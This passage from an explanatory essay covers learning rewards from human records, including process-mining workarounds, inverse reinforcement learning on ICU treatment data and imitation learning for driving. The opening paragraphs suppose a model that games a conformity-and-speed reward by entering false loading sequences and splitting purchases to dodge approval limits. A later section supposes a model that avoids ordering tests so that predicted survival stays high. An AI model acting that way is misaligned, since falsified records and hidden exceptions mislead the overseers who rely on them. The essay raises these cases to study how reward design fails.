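A reward for following the prescribed sequence penalises an employee who helps a customer by loading a truck out of order and records it truthfully. A model trained on this reward alone would let the truck leave without the goods. If the developer adds a bonus for speed, the model would score highest by loading first and entering a false sequence, so training would teach it to conceal exceptions.

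Purchase limits create the same incentive. Suppose purchases above 5,000 need a director's approval, which takes two weeks. A model rewarded for conformity and speed could split a purchase of 8,000 into two of 4,000. The goods would arrive sooner, and the log would show no violation because each step followed the rules. Experienced employees had found this trick on their own. A conformity reward generally discourages the workarounds that software can detect, so the ones it can't detect remain the quickest way to a high score.

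Weak evidence suggests that people make similar substitutions. In Outmazgin and Soffer's data, people bypassed an activity less often when many unauthorised colleagues could perform it (a correlation of −0.393). Outmazgin and Soffer interpret this as a trade-off between skipping a step and having the wrong person do it, although the result was only just statistically significant.

Rewarding a model for following the usual path instead of the official one creates a different problem. At the medical equipment company, where three quarters of purchase requests bypassed a step, such a model could learn to skip approvals. Some of those approvals may have been pointless and others may have prevented fraud, but you can't tell which from how often people skipped them.

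The method that van der Waal and colleagues used in Utrecht suggests a better approach. Software would pick out unusual cases, and people who know the work would say which were mistakes and which helped the work proceed. A grader could then credit justified exceptions if the model recorded them openly. *Using process mining for workarounds analysis in context* (2023), a study of a smaller company, also found that people have to interpret the results, and that incomplete official process models make workarounds harder to detect.

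### What process data can still supply

Van der Aalst argues that organisations can't make much progress with AI unless they connect it to event data. He observes that companies use AI for single tasks such as writing reports, but rarely to improve a whole process, because a general-purpose model has no access to the company's orders, delays and handovers. Process mining provides that access and turns a vague complaint into a learning problem. For instance, once a process map reveals a bottleneck, every case that passed through it becomes a training example, with the delay as the quantity to predict.

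He also works for Celonis, which sells object-centric process mining software, so he has an interest in the conclusion. Part of the argument is also out of date. He reports that language models gave unreliable answers when researchers only sent them a description of a process, and he recommends that mining software do the calculations. Current models can write and run such calculations themselves, but they still need the company's data. A model cannot work out from general ability how long a particular company's director takes to approve a purchase.

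An event log is probably more useful to a reward designer as a description of the workplace than as a standard of good work. It can show how many claims arrive on a Monday, how long reports take, which approvals people avoid and how often closed cases reopen. A developer building a simulated office needs all of this information and would otherwise have to invent it.

An object-centric log could recover some of what the burst-pipe record left out. When each claim is a separate case, two claims for the same kitchen floor have separate histories, and both payments look correct. If the log also links every claim to an address, and both policies are with the same insurer, the two payments appear together. A grader could then deduct points for the second payment, even if nobody had written down the colleague's warning.

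## Rewards inferred from doctors' treatment records

An event log can show which steps people took, but a developer still has to decide which steps to reward. In inverse reinforcement learning, the developer instead tries to infer the reward from the records by working out what the people were trying to achieve. Researchers have tried this in intensive care, where charts record a patient's condition and treatment many times a day. Most of them use MIMIC, a public database of intensive care stays at a Boston hospital.

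Inferred rewards are appealing because they might include goals that doctors don't think to mention. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez (2020), in *Interpretable Batch IRL to Extract Clinician Goals in ICU Hypotension Management*, give the example of an intensive care doctor explaining why they prescribe a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. The doctor might mention raising the pressure but not keeping the dose low because the drug has its own dangers. The doses in the chart depend on both goals.

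### How the inference works

A typical method has five steps:

1. Divide each patient's stay into short periods. The state is what the chart contains for that period, such as blood pressure and heart rate, and the action is the treatment the doctor gave.
2. Choose what the reward can depend on. In the simplest version it is a weighted sum of a few quantities, and the task is to find the weights.
3. Guess some weights and calculate Q(s, a), the total reward a doctor could expect after taking action a in state s and choosing well from then on.
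4. Calculate how probable the recorded treatments would be if the doctors were pursuing this reward.
5. Adjust the weights and repeat, looking for those that make the records most probable.

The fourth step requires an assumption about how goals lead to actions. A common one is that people usually choose the better action but sometimes slip, and slip less often when more is at stake:

P(a | s) = e^(αQ(s, a)) / (sum of e^(αQ(s, b)) over all available actions b)

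The number α measures how reliably a doctor chooses the option with the higher value. Suppose treating a patient has a value of 2 and waiting has a value of 1. A doctor with α = 1 treats in 73% of such cases, and a doctor with α = 3 treats in 95%. A doctor with α = 0 chooses at random.

The third step is especially difficult in medicine. A robot can try an action to see what happens, but researchers with only a database have to estimate how patients would have responded to treatments they didn't receive. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez's program based these estimates on what happened to similar patients who did receive the treatment. This works only if the patients were alike in the ways that mattered, including ways nobody recorded.

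### Seven weights for a ventilator

Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, studied when doctors take patients off a ventilator and how heavily they sedate them. They divided the records of 707 admissions into ten-minute periods and held back 141 admissions for testing. They left out patients who died in hospital, so the inferred reward doesn't reflect how doctors treat dying patients.

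Hospital guidelines supplied the parts of the reward, and the program inferred the weights. Equal weights would be about 0.14 each.

| Part of the reward | Inferred weight |
|---|---|
| Vital signs within the normal range | 0.26 |
| Sharp changes in vital signs (a penalty) | 0.06 |
| Taking the patient off the ventilator | 0.18 |
| Keeping the patient off it | 0.12 |
| Being off it with poor oxygen readings (a penalty) | 0.08 |
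| Further time on the ventilator | 0.28 |
| Putting the patient on the ventilator (a penalty) | 0.02 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that doctors care most about keeping vital signs stable and limiting further time on the ventilator, but the evidence is weak. They judged each reward by how often the treatment it favours matched what the doctors did. The inferred weights matched 53.9% of decisions, equal weights 53.5%, and three random sets of weights only 14% to 24%. The records therefore rule out some rewards, but they barely distinguish the inferred weights from equal ones. The largest weight is on further time on the ventilator, which the text treats as a penalty but the printed formula adds to the reward. Taken literally, the formula implies that doctors prefer to keep patients on ventilators longer, though this may be a misprint.

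Both of the better rewards matched over 99% of the decisions about ventilation and about 54% of those about sedation. The program could do very well on ventilation just by predicting no change, because it knew who was on a ventilator and patients rarely go on or off one within any given ten minutes.

In the same study, Yu and colleagues had first tried a method that compares averages, such as the typical length of stay, between the doctors' treatment and the program's, but it never converged on an answer. They attribute this to factors that affected the averages but had little to do with the quality of treatment, including individual doctors' habits and a shortage of intensive care beds. A doctor who takes a patient off the ventilator because another patient needs the bed is doing coordination work. A program with no record of the other patient can only attribute that decision to the first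 patient's vital signs.

### What one intensivist recognised

Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez wanted a reward that a doctor could read and criticise. They studied treatment for low blood pressure in 16,502 patients. Each of the 25 possible actions combined one of five levels of vasopressors with one of five levels of intravenous fluids. Their method trains one program to choose treatments and another to distinguish those choices from the doctors'. The second program's output becomes the reward for the first, which improves until its treatments are hard to tell from the doctors'.

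The intensivists interviewed for the study tended to think in ranges, such as acceptable or worrying, so the program divided each measurement into low, medium and high. Every added measurement multiplies the number of combinations, so the reward used only five measurements, chosen with clinicians. That gives 243 combinations, and only about 73 of them received a reward or penalty of any size. Low blood pressure with little urine and a fast heart rate scored very badly. Keeping the reward readable reduced agreement with the doctors. The resulting treatments matched theirs in 64.4% of cases, compared with 71.1% for an unrestricted reward and 73.7% for a program that simply imitated the doctors.

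A practising intensivist reviewed the reward. He agreed that higher blood pressure and more urine were the goals of these treatments, and most of the extreme scores made sense to him. One boundary for low blood pressure, about 47, was lower than he expected, but he could explain it, since a doctor might act at 55 to avoid reaching 47. The scores in the middle of the scale were less convincing. In places they gave more weight to creatinine, a measure of kidney function, than to blood pressure, although these drugs do little for creatinine. They also varied when the researchers ran the program again.

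The doctor's review of the scores is a better test than matching alone, because it can expose a reward that predicts well for bad reasons. But it was one doctor's opinion, and he could most easily confirm goals he already knew about. His recognition is weaker evidence for the unstated goals that make the method attractive. The scores he found odd could have been program errors or real habits he wasn't aware of.

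### Many goals fit the same treatment

Better data would help these studies, but some of the uncertainty would remain even with a perfect record of every treatment. Ng and Russell pointed out in 2000 that a constant reward makes every course of action optimal. If a patient's recovery and death both earn 5 points, no treatment is better than any other, so this reward is consistent with anything the doctor did. Under a constant reward, the formula with α predicts random treatment. Real charts don't show that, so the formula rules out a constant reward, but it relies on an assumption about how reliably doctors pursue their goals.

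That assumption introduces an ambiguity because the formula contains only the product of α and Q. A careful doctor who sees a small difference between two treatments behaves exactly like a careless one who sees a large difference.

Two rewards can also differ without leading to different decisions. Suppose one reward gives 10 extra points whenever a patient's blood pressure rises to normal, and takes them back when it falls again or the patient leaves the ward. If early and late points count equally, these points add up to the same total for a given patient whatever the doctor does, so they don't change which treatment is best. Someone reading the reward might still conclude that the doctor was aiming for normal blood pressure.

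In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Skalse and Abate work out exactly which ambiguities in an inferred reward remain under the usual assumptions about behaviour. Some involve only bonuses that cancel out, and these are harmless. A more serious ambiguity is between rewards that have the same average. Suppose a drug cures half of the patients who receive it. A reward of 10 for a cure and 0 for a failure averages 5, and so does a reward of 5 for either result, so the doctor's choices look the same under both. If a new version of the drug cures 90%, the first reward's average rises to 9, which favours using the drug more. The second reward's average stays at 5, so a model trained on it would get no more reward for using the better drug.

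Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider what happens when the person may also make mistakes. They treat behaviour as the product of a reward and a planner, which is whatever turns the person's goals into actions. Any reward can then explain any behaviour if combined with a suitable planner. A doctor who treats low blood pressure might be

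- a competent doctor who wants patients to live;
- a doctor who wants patients to die and always chooses the worst way to achieve it;
- a doctor with no goals who follows a fixed routine;
- a doctor who values giving exactly these treatments for their own sake.

Charts from any ward would look the same whether the doctor was competent and wanted patients to recover, wanted to kill them but always chose the actions that least served that aim, followed a fixed routine, or valued the treatments themselves. Scientists usually choose between such explanations by preferring the simplest, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work here. The fixed routine and the doctor who values the treatments themselves take hardly more description than the behaviour alone. The murderous doctor is about as simple to describe as the competent one, because only the goal and the way of pursuing it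 are reversed. A realistic account of a person, with particular goals and biases, is more complicated than these degenerate explanations.

They conclude that the learner needs assumptions about people that no amount of observation can supply. Everyone already assumes that doctors mostly try to help, which makes the extreme cases easy to dismiss but is less useful for ordinary questions. If doctors give less fluid at night, they might want patients to sleep, or they might be tired. The inferred reward would teach a model to copy the habit if the learner assumed the first explanation, and to avoid it if the learner assumed the second.

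The choice of assumption matters because, as Skalse and Abate observe in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the standard models of behaviour are wrong in most applications. Some errors, such as a wrong value of α, do little damage because they only stretch or shrink the reward. But a wrong assumption about how far ahead the doctor looks, or about how patients respond to treatment, can change which treatments the inferred reward favours. Missing information easily causes errors about how patients respond.

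### Twenty patients who look ill

In a hypothetical example, 100 patients have the same recorded blood pressure. A doctor treats the 20 who look ill, and 6 of them die. Of the 80 left untreated, 4 die. The chart doesn't record how ill the patients looked, so the two groups appear similar, and the treatment appears to raise the death rate from 5% to 30%.

Suppose that 10 of the 20 treated patients would have died without treatment, so the doctor saved four lives. A model rewarded for survival (+1 if the patient lives, −1 if the patient dies) would estimate the value of treating as 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 and the value of waiting as 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. It would treat nobody and predict 5 deaths in the next 100 patients, but 14 would die.

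Inverse reinforcement learning also leads to a policy of never treating. The doctor seems to have faced the same situation 100 times and waited 80 times. Under the formula with α, this means that the doctor prefers waiting by ln(80/20), or about 1.39, and treated by mistake the other 20 times. A model trained on the inferred reward would avoid these supposed mistakes by never treating. It would also score well on the usual test, because never treating matches 80% of the doctor's decisions.

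*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formal example of this failure, in which the learner does worse than the expert because only the expert could see something that influenced both the action and the result. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) divides such hidden influences into those the expert sees but imperfect logging may omit, and those nobody sees. A patient's appearance is the first kind, which is more troubling for a learner because seeing it is part of what makes the expert good.

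Similar mistakes have occurred with real data. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes models that predicted which pneumonia patients would die and rated asthma as protective. Doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous, so they usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate below that of other patients. The hidden factor here was the treatment, rather than the doctors' judgment as in the invented example, and it made a dangerous condition look safe. A model rewarded for sending home patients with a low predicted risk would learn to send home people with asthma. Caruana and colleagues could see the problem because their model was simple enough to read, and they could correct it by hand.

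Treatment records also reflect doctors' judgment, sometimes in places a researcher wouldn't look, such as which tests were ordered and when. A blood test in the middle of the night, for example, often means that somebody is worried about the patient. In *Biases in electronic health record data due to processes within the healthcare system*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) examined laboratory tests for 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of 272 tests, whether the test was ordered, regardless of its result, was associated with whether the patient survived. They compared the timing of the order with the test result for 174 tests, and the timing predicted survival better in 118 of them.

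A learner can use this to recover some of what the doctor saw. In the invented example, the doctor might have ordered an extra test for each of the 20 patients who looked ill, and the program could then separate them from the rest. But if a model orders the tests instead, a test at night no longer means that somebody has seen something wrong. And if the model's reward is the patient's predicted survival, it may learn to avoid ordering tests at night, because the prediction falls whenever it orders one.

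Ren and Liao (2026), in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, describe a case where the hidden information is a decision to stop trying to prolong life, which the data did not label. In sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, high blood lactate is a warning sign, and guidelines recommend adjusting treatment in response. But when a dying patient moves to comfort care, staff withdraw vasopressors while lactate may still be very high.

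Ren and Liao trained one model to imitate recorded treatment, using the treatment given earlier in the stay as an input. They then raised only the lactate value in the test cases. The model reduced treatment by about 15% at fairly high lactate levels, and by less at the highest levels. A second model, which didn't have earlier treatments as an input and used several corrections for bias, increased treatment by about 10%. The first model scored better on the usual measures. Its error in predicting the doctors' doses was far smaller (0.0098 against 0.0742), and its estimated value was slightly higher.

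Comfort care is a plausible explanation, but Ren and Liao could not confirm it without the missing labels. Changing lactate alone also creates some unrealistic patients. The second model's agreement with a guideline's general direction doesn't show that its doses would be safe. But the experiment convincingly shows that a model can be better than another at predicting what doctors do and still respond worse to a warning sign.

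### A reward for survival

Developers can choose a goal themselves instead of inferring the doctors' goals. The best-known example is the AI Clinician, a program that recommends doses of fluids and vasopressors for sepsis. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) presents it as a demonstration that reinforcement learning can find useful recommendations in intensive care data. The program's reward is zero until the end of the record, then positive if the patient survived and negative by the same amount if the patient died.

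*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how doctors respond to such advice, cites a possible fall in mortality from around 13% to around 5%, estimated from past records rather than measured in patients treated on the program's advice. The original 2018 study also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give the recommended doses. As with the recommender for insurance claims, hidden judgment could produce this pattern by itself. In the invented example, a policy of treating nobody would show the same pattern, because 5% of patients died when the doctor's choice matched the policy and 30% died when it did not.

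The AI Clinician used dozens of measurements besides blood pressure, so it could detect much of what makes a patient look ill, but how much it missed is unknown. In 2019, Gottesman and colleagues, who included members of the AI Clinician team, published guidelines for judging this kind of research. One of the main questions they raise is whether the program had access to all the variables that influenced the doctors' decisions.

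Other critics object to using survival as the reward. *Smart Imitator* (Perera, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that survival is known too late to show which of many treatment decisions helped. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026) adds that a survival reward scores a patient who walks out of hospital the same as one who depends on a ventilator. A survival reward also counts a death in comfort care as a complete failure, even if the patient asked for that care. This would give a model that consistently maximized the reward an incentive to keep treating such patients.

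Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, compared an AI system's recommendations with the original treatment of 6,928 sepsis patients. The recommendations were better overall but significantly worse in complex cases. The researchers then gave 228 critical care physicians six complex decisions. Physicians who saw simple recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time. They would have chosen it 31.8% of the time if they had always followed the advice. The comparison with original treatment relies on past records, so judgment that wasn't recorded could affect it too. But the experiment suggests that physicians can make up for some of what the system lacks, as long as they are free to disagree with it.

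### Mistakes or missing information

When a doctor treats seemingly identical patients differently, a researcher has to decide whether to attribute the difference to the doctor or to flaws in the data. Researchers made opposite choices in two studies of the same database.

In *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024) attribute treatment that scores poorly under the inferred reward to mistakes by the doctor. They sorted the recorded conditions of 4,488 patients with low blood pressure and 6,224 with sepsis into 200 groups for each disease, and inferred a reward from the treatments. They then measured how far each patient's treatment fell short of the best available under this reward, removed the worst half of the cases, and inferred the reward again. In the invented example, this method would remove the 20 treated patients first, and the second reward would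 then be based on a doctor who never treats anyone.

Still, doctors make mistakes, some of them systematic. Bovenzi and colleagues compared treatment policies for sepsis before and after this pruning and found that the expected reward rose more for Black patients than for white patients. Black patients may have received worse treatment, which a model that copied every decision would continue. Another possibility is that their charts omitted more of what mattered in their care.

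*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) assumes instead that the doctors were nearly always right. Its method first infers an ordinary reward from the chart, then keeps it fixed and looks for the smallest adjustment to each patient's reward that would make the doctor's choices look sensible. A large adjustment means a lot of information may be missing. In tests on simulated journeys, where the researchers knew what they had hidden from the learner, one hidden fact required an average adjustment of about 1.2, and two independent facts required 2.7.

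For low blood pressure in intensive care, the ordinary reward matched 63.2% of treatments, and the adjustments raised this to 89.4%. When the program was given only the time, without the patient's measurements, it needed adjustments more than twice as large (13.7 against 5.6) to reach a similar match. This supports using the size of the adjustment as a measure of missing information. The 89.4% is less informative, because the program fitted each patient's adjustment to the same decisions it then had to match. Hidden information could account for most of the treatments that the ordinary reward didn't match, but the result doesn't show that those treatments came from good judgment.

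Benac and Doshi-Velez worked on both studies, which suggests that the choice depends on what the researcher wants to find out. Benac and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on a prior belief in the doctors' expertise and cannot recover the missing information. The method is probably most useful as a warning. If the required adjustments are large, a developer should collect better data before training anything on the reward.

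Perera and colleagues searched 19,711 sepsis records for decisions that had immediate bad effects when a better option seemed available. They trained one model to copy these decisions and another to avoid them, and mixed the two to make a third. They then learned a reward that ranked the avoiding model highest, the mixture second and the copying model lowest. They report an estimated mortality 19.6% lower than under the best competing method. They acknowledge that several rewards could explain the behaviour, and that their method picks one. The method's weak point is how it identifies bad decisions. If a doctor gives a strong drug because the patient is visibly getting worse, and the patient continues to decline, the drug may look like the cause.

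### Adding what the chart leaves out

More varied records can settle some of these questions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Amin and Singh showing that, if people always act optimally, watching them in enough different environments removes the ambiguities that matter. For example, if a drug becomes scarce, the choice of who still receives it shows where doctors think it does the most good. But variety doesn't help much when the records from every environment leave out the same information. Tan and colleagues checked their results on 4,404 patients in Amsterdam and found similar but weaker patterns, which is evidence that the results don't depend on one hospital's habits. However, doctors in Amsterdam also treat patients who look ill, so judgments missing from the records could produce the same pattern in both cities.

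Asking the doctor is more direct. In the invented example, the chart could have a box for whether the patient looks ill. The records would then show that the doctor treated every patient with a ticked box and nobody else, and a program could infer that the doctor treats ill patients on purpose. It still couldn't tell whether the doctor was right to treat them, because no ill patient went untreated. Finding that out requires a comparison in which something other than the patient's condition decides who gets treated, as in a randomised trial.

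Doctors already answer some of these questions in writing. Tan and colleagues had a language model read the discharge summaries of sepsis patients and rate each stay from 1 (a sudden and perhaps avoidable death) to 5 (a good recovery). In a sample of 150 summaries, the model agreed with clinicians almost as well as they agreed with each other (0.910 against 0.917 on a scale where 1 is full agreement). They then trained a reward so that a stay with a higher rating would usually earn a higher total. If R₁ and R₂ are the totals for two stays, the basic formula for the probability that the first is better is

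P = e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂))

The resulting reward correlated more strongly with days free of organ support than a survival reward did (0.48 against 0.38). Treatment closer to the trained policy was also associated with faster recovery and lower doses, with a similar relation to mortality. These are associations in past data, and the invented example shows how such comparisons can mislead.

The summaries can include things that measurements miss, such as a decision to move to comfort care. But staff write them after they know how the stay ended, and partly to justify the treatment, as Garfinkel found with clinic files. The added information also goes only into the reward, while the policy that chooses treatments still uses 48 recorded variables. Training can therefore reward the policy for helping certain patients even if those variables don't distinguish them from others. *Participatory-informed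 preference optimization (PiPrO)*, which compares ways of learning medical goals, lists methods in which doctors and patients state their preferences. Those preferences could include what the patient wants, which can't be reliably inferred from a doctor's doses or a survival reward.

The condition in which people leave their surroundings also gives information about their preferences. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) imagine a robot that enters a room with an unbroken vase in the middle of the floor. People have been walking through the room for a long time, and would have broken the vase by now if they hadn't been careful. The robot can therefore infer that it should walk round the vase, although nobody mentioned it and the robot never saw anybody avoid it. The method works by modelling what people might have done before the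 robot arrived, and giving more weight to rewards that would have led them to leave the room as it is.

This method could recover some of the work that charts omit. A clear path to the emergency trolley on a busy ward shows that somebody keeps moving things out of the way, even if no record mentions it. A model that inferred this could learn not to park a bed there. But the method requires information about what would have happened without anybody's effort. Shah and colleagues include a room where the vase stands far from anyone's path, so its survival reveals nothing about what people want. The untreated patients in the invented example raise the same difficulty. Most were well the next morning, but a program could infer from this that the doctor had chosen correctly only if it already had information about which patients would have recovered anyway.

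## Imitating recorded human driving

When a model learned from recorded work fails, the records may lack data, or the model may have inferred the wrong reasons for what the professional did. It is hard to tell which with hospital charts, but easier with driving. A car's sensors can record nearly everything outside the driver's head, but they don't record which part of the scene made the driver brake.

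In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a driving model for Waymo, the driverless car company, on about 60 days of continuous human driving. The model received a top-down picture of the roads, stop signs, traffic lights, speed limits, planned route, nearby road users and the car's own recent path. It had to predict where the driver went over the next two seconds. Few workplaces have records this complete, but the picture shows every road user as a plain box, so a pedestrian waving the car through looks the same as one standing still.

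### How small errors add up

Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, treats each moment in the log as a separate example and trains a model to predict the driver's action from the situation. But once the model is driving, its own actions determine the next situation. If it steers slightly too far to the right, it gets closer to the kerb than the recorded driver ever did. It then has no example to copy and may steer even worse.

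Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how fast such errors can compound. Suppose a model chooses the wrong action in a share ε of the situations the expert faced, a task has T steps, and each step costs at most 1. The model's cost can then exceed the expert's by as much as

εT²

For ε = 0.01 and T = 100, this is 100, the worst possible result. A model that always gets the first step wrong could reach it, even if it would get the other 99 right on the expert's path, because it has left that path and may get them all wrong. If the errors are spread evenly and one slip ruins every later step, the expected number of wrong steps is about 37, far more than the 1 that a 1% error rate over 100 steps seems to imply.

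Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The developer trains a model on the expert's log and lets it act. The expert then states what they would have done in each situation the model reached, including those it reached by mistake. The developer adds these answers to the data, trains a new model and repeats the process.

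With DAgger, the extra cost is roughly uεT, where ε is now the error rate in situations the models themselves reach. The number u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover almost immediately, u is about 1, and the extra cost in the example falls from 100 to about 1. But if a mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before.

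DAgger worked better than earlier methods in two video games, including a racing game where the expert was a person. But it requires an expert who can answer new questions, so it can't be used with only an archive of finished work.

### Brake lights and stopped cars

A model can also copy actions accurately for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. In a recording, the light predicts braking from one moment to the next very well, so a model that sees the dashboard may learn to brake only when the light is already on. That rule is useless when the model has to start braking itself. If the developer hides the dashboard, the model has to learn from cues such as a pedestrian in the road.

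De Haan and colleagues used the brake light as an illustration and tested the same problem in simple control tasks and Atari games by showing the model its previous action. In Pong, this made the model better at predicting the expert's moves but worse at playing. They also reproduce results from an earlier driving experiment in the game Grand Theft Auto V. A model that saw the car's past positions predicted the driving in held-out demonstrations better than one that did not, but it drove about half as far (145 against 269) and had nearly twice as many collisions.

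Bansal and colleagues expected this problem at stop signs. A model given its recent path might learn to stop only if it is already slowing down. They hid the past path in half the training examples, then tested the final model in 20 simulated scenes with and without stop signs. It responded to the signs correctly in all of them. OpenCUA's developers removed a similar clue by using screenshots from before the mouse began to move.

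Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) found in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* that some cars trained to imitate a recorded driver stopped and then stayed stopped. The recorded driver was a program in a simulator, with exact information about the surrounding traffic. When its car was stopped at a red light, it was very likely to still be stopped a moment later, so the models learned to associate low speed with not accelerating.

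Codevilla and colleagues trained models on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, and the share of trips that failed because the car wouldn't move increased with the amount of data. Models trained on only 10 hours produced most of the best results. Training the model to also predict the car's speed from the image reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

They also trained two models on identical data, changing only the random seed, which affects the model's initial weights and the order of the training examples. One model had more collisions, while the other tended to stop even when there was no danger. The habits a model learns from recorded driving can therefore depend partly on chance.

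In these examples, the camera recorded the real reason for the driver's action, whether a pedestrian, a stop sign or a traffic light. But nothing in the log marked it as the reason, and something else predicted the action equally well. To solve this, de Haan and colleagues train a model that can work with any subset of its inputs, then find the right subset by asking an expert or by letting the model act and scoring the results. Both options require information from outside the log. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes the same problem in reward functions learned from people's preferences.

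### Invented mishaps and written penalties

Bansal and colleagues found that their model was not good enough when it only imitated logged human driving. It could get stuck behind a car parked on a narrow street, or hit the car. The log contained no collisions, so the model had no direct evidence that collisions were bad.

They therefore created artificial mishaps. They took recorded stretches of driving, moved the car by up to half a metre in each direction, turned it by up to 60 degrees, and calculated a smooth path back to the original route. Some of these paths hit other cars or left the road. They also added penalties for predicted paths that did either. For a random half of the training examples, they switched off imitation and used only these penalties and similar terms.

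In 20 simulated scenes where the car started off-centre before a bend, the imitation-only model never recovered and the final model always did. When a parked car was in the way, the imitation-only model hit it about half the time, and the final model hit it 10% of the time. The final model also drove a real car, although Bansal and colleagues judged it not yet fully competitive with conventional planning software. It was sometimes too aggressive, and in two of 20 scenes it grazed the edge of the road while trying to pass a slow car.

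Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, went further and combined imitation with reinforcement learning. They used over 100,000 miles of human driving in San Francisco and a short reward function written by hand. If d is the distance in metres to the nearest vehicle, the collision part of the reward is

min(d − 1, 0)

A car 0.4 metres from another gets −0.6, and a car more than a metre away gets 0. A similar term penalises getting too close to the edge of the road or leaving it. The reward has no terms for traffic rules, comfort or reaching the destination, because the model was supposed to learn those from the log.

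The table compares models trained on the hardest tenth of the scenes. A failure is any collision or departure from the road during a ten-second scene.

| Training method | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Distance covered relative to the human driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying recorded actions | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Imitation practised in simulation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
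| Safety reward alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Copying plus the safety reward | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest scenes, the combination of imitation and a simple reward failed 38% less often than the better of the two imitation methods. This is good evidence that a simple reward can supply what a log of competent driving lacks. But the reward alone did badly, producing swerving and abrupt acceleration, so human records evidently contain a lot about ordinary driving that the reward left out.

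Across all scenes, however, the combined model failed slightly more often than the imitation model trained in simulation, and it covered less distance. Adding a small reward for progress recovered much of the distance without making the car much less safe. Lu and colleagues examined 40 failures of the combined model and 40 of the imitation model. Seven of the combined model's failures involved straying into another lane or merging badly, compared with none of the imitation model's. The reward did not cover lanes, which may explain the difference, but the sample is small.

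All of these tests took place in simulation, where the other road users repeated their recorded movements and could not react. If the model drove more slowly than the original driver, the car behind might run into it. Such collisions accounted for 15 of the combined model's 40 failures, and some of them may be due more to the simulator than to the model's driving.

### Closeness to the log and quality of driving

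The easiest way to test a driving model is to compare its predictions with a log. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, checked this method by training 45 models and having them drive in a simulator. Among the better half of the models, the correlation between steering error and the share of trips completed had a magnitude of only 0.39, where 1 is perfect. Two models had similar prediction errors, but one completed most of its trips and the other crashed on every one. The model that crashed had made a large mistake in a turn, which didn't show in its average error.

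The correlation rose to 0.77 when the test included images from cameras pointing left and right. Those images approximate the view from a car that has turned off course, so they test whether the model can recover. Similarly, Bansal and colleagues' imitation-only model matched the log more closely than their final model but drove much worse.

Later work with real recordings confirmed the mismatch. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) reports that a rule-based planner over twenty years old drove better in simulation than the best learned planners, which had mostly been trained to predict human driving. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) reports much the same result but notes that the simulated traffic followed rules similar to the old planner's, which may have given that planner an unfair advantage.

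These results are also relevant to the reward for resembling a merged patch and to the practice of judging treatment policies by how often they match doctors' decisions, since both measure closeness to a record. In driving, researchers could let the model act, and they saw that closeness to the record guaranteed little about how well it drove.

### What current systems do with human logs

Human logs and imitation remain central to driving research. *LEAD* (2025) calls imitation learning the standard approach for systems that go directly from sensor data to driving. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning is most useful as a supplement, for example to teach a model to recover from its own errors.

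In *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Waymo researchers added human ratings of alternative paths to recorded driving. They collected 4,021 scenes of situations that make up less than 0.03% of driving, such as a scooter falling in front of the car. Some of the recorded driving was automated. In the scenes used for scoring, trained raters graded three possible five-second paths from 0 to 10, deducting two points for each problem with safety, legality or reaction time and one for each case of unnecessary braking or inefficiency.

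A model gets the full mark of a rated path if it stays within a set distance of that path. If it strays to x times that distance, with x above 1, the mark s becomes

s × 0.1^(x − 1)

A model that strays 20% farther than allowed from a path rated 10 gets about 6.3. The final score uses the best match among the three paths, averages the results at two points in time, and is never below 4.

Across 19 submitted models, this score was only mildly related to closeness to the log. One model was among the closest to the log but scored well below most others. Xu and colleagues also compare two models that used reinforcement learning. Poutine, rewarded with the raters' score, reached 7.99, and AutoVLA, rewarded for closeness to the log, reached 7.56. They attribute Poutine's larger improvement from reinforcement learning mainly to its reward. But the models also differed in their training data, and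 Poutine was tested on the same score it had trained on.

The ratings give a model raters' opinions on what the driver could have done instead, which no log contains. But the raters could see how the other road users went on to move, which the driver could not have known. A good path that is unlike all three rated ones also gets a low score. Researchers still use the measure, and *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) applies it to a recent driving model, Alpamayo 1.5.

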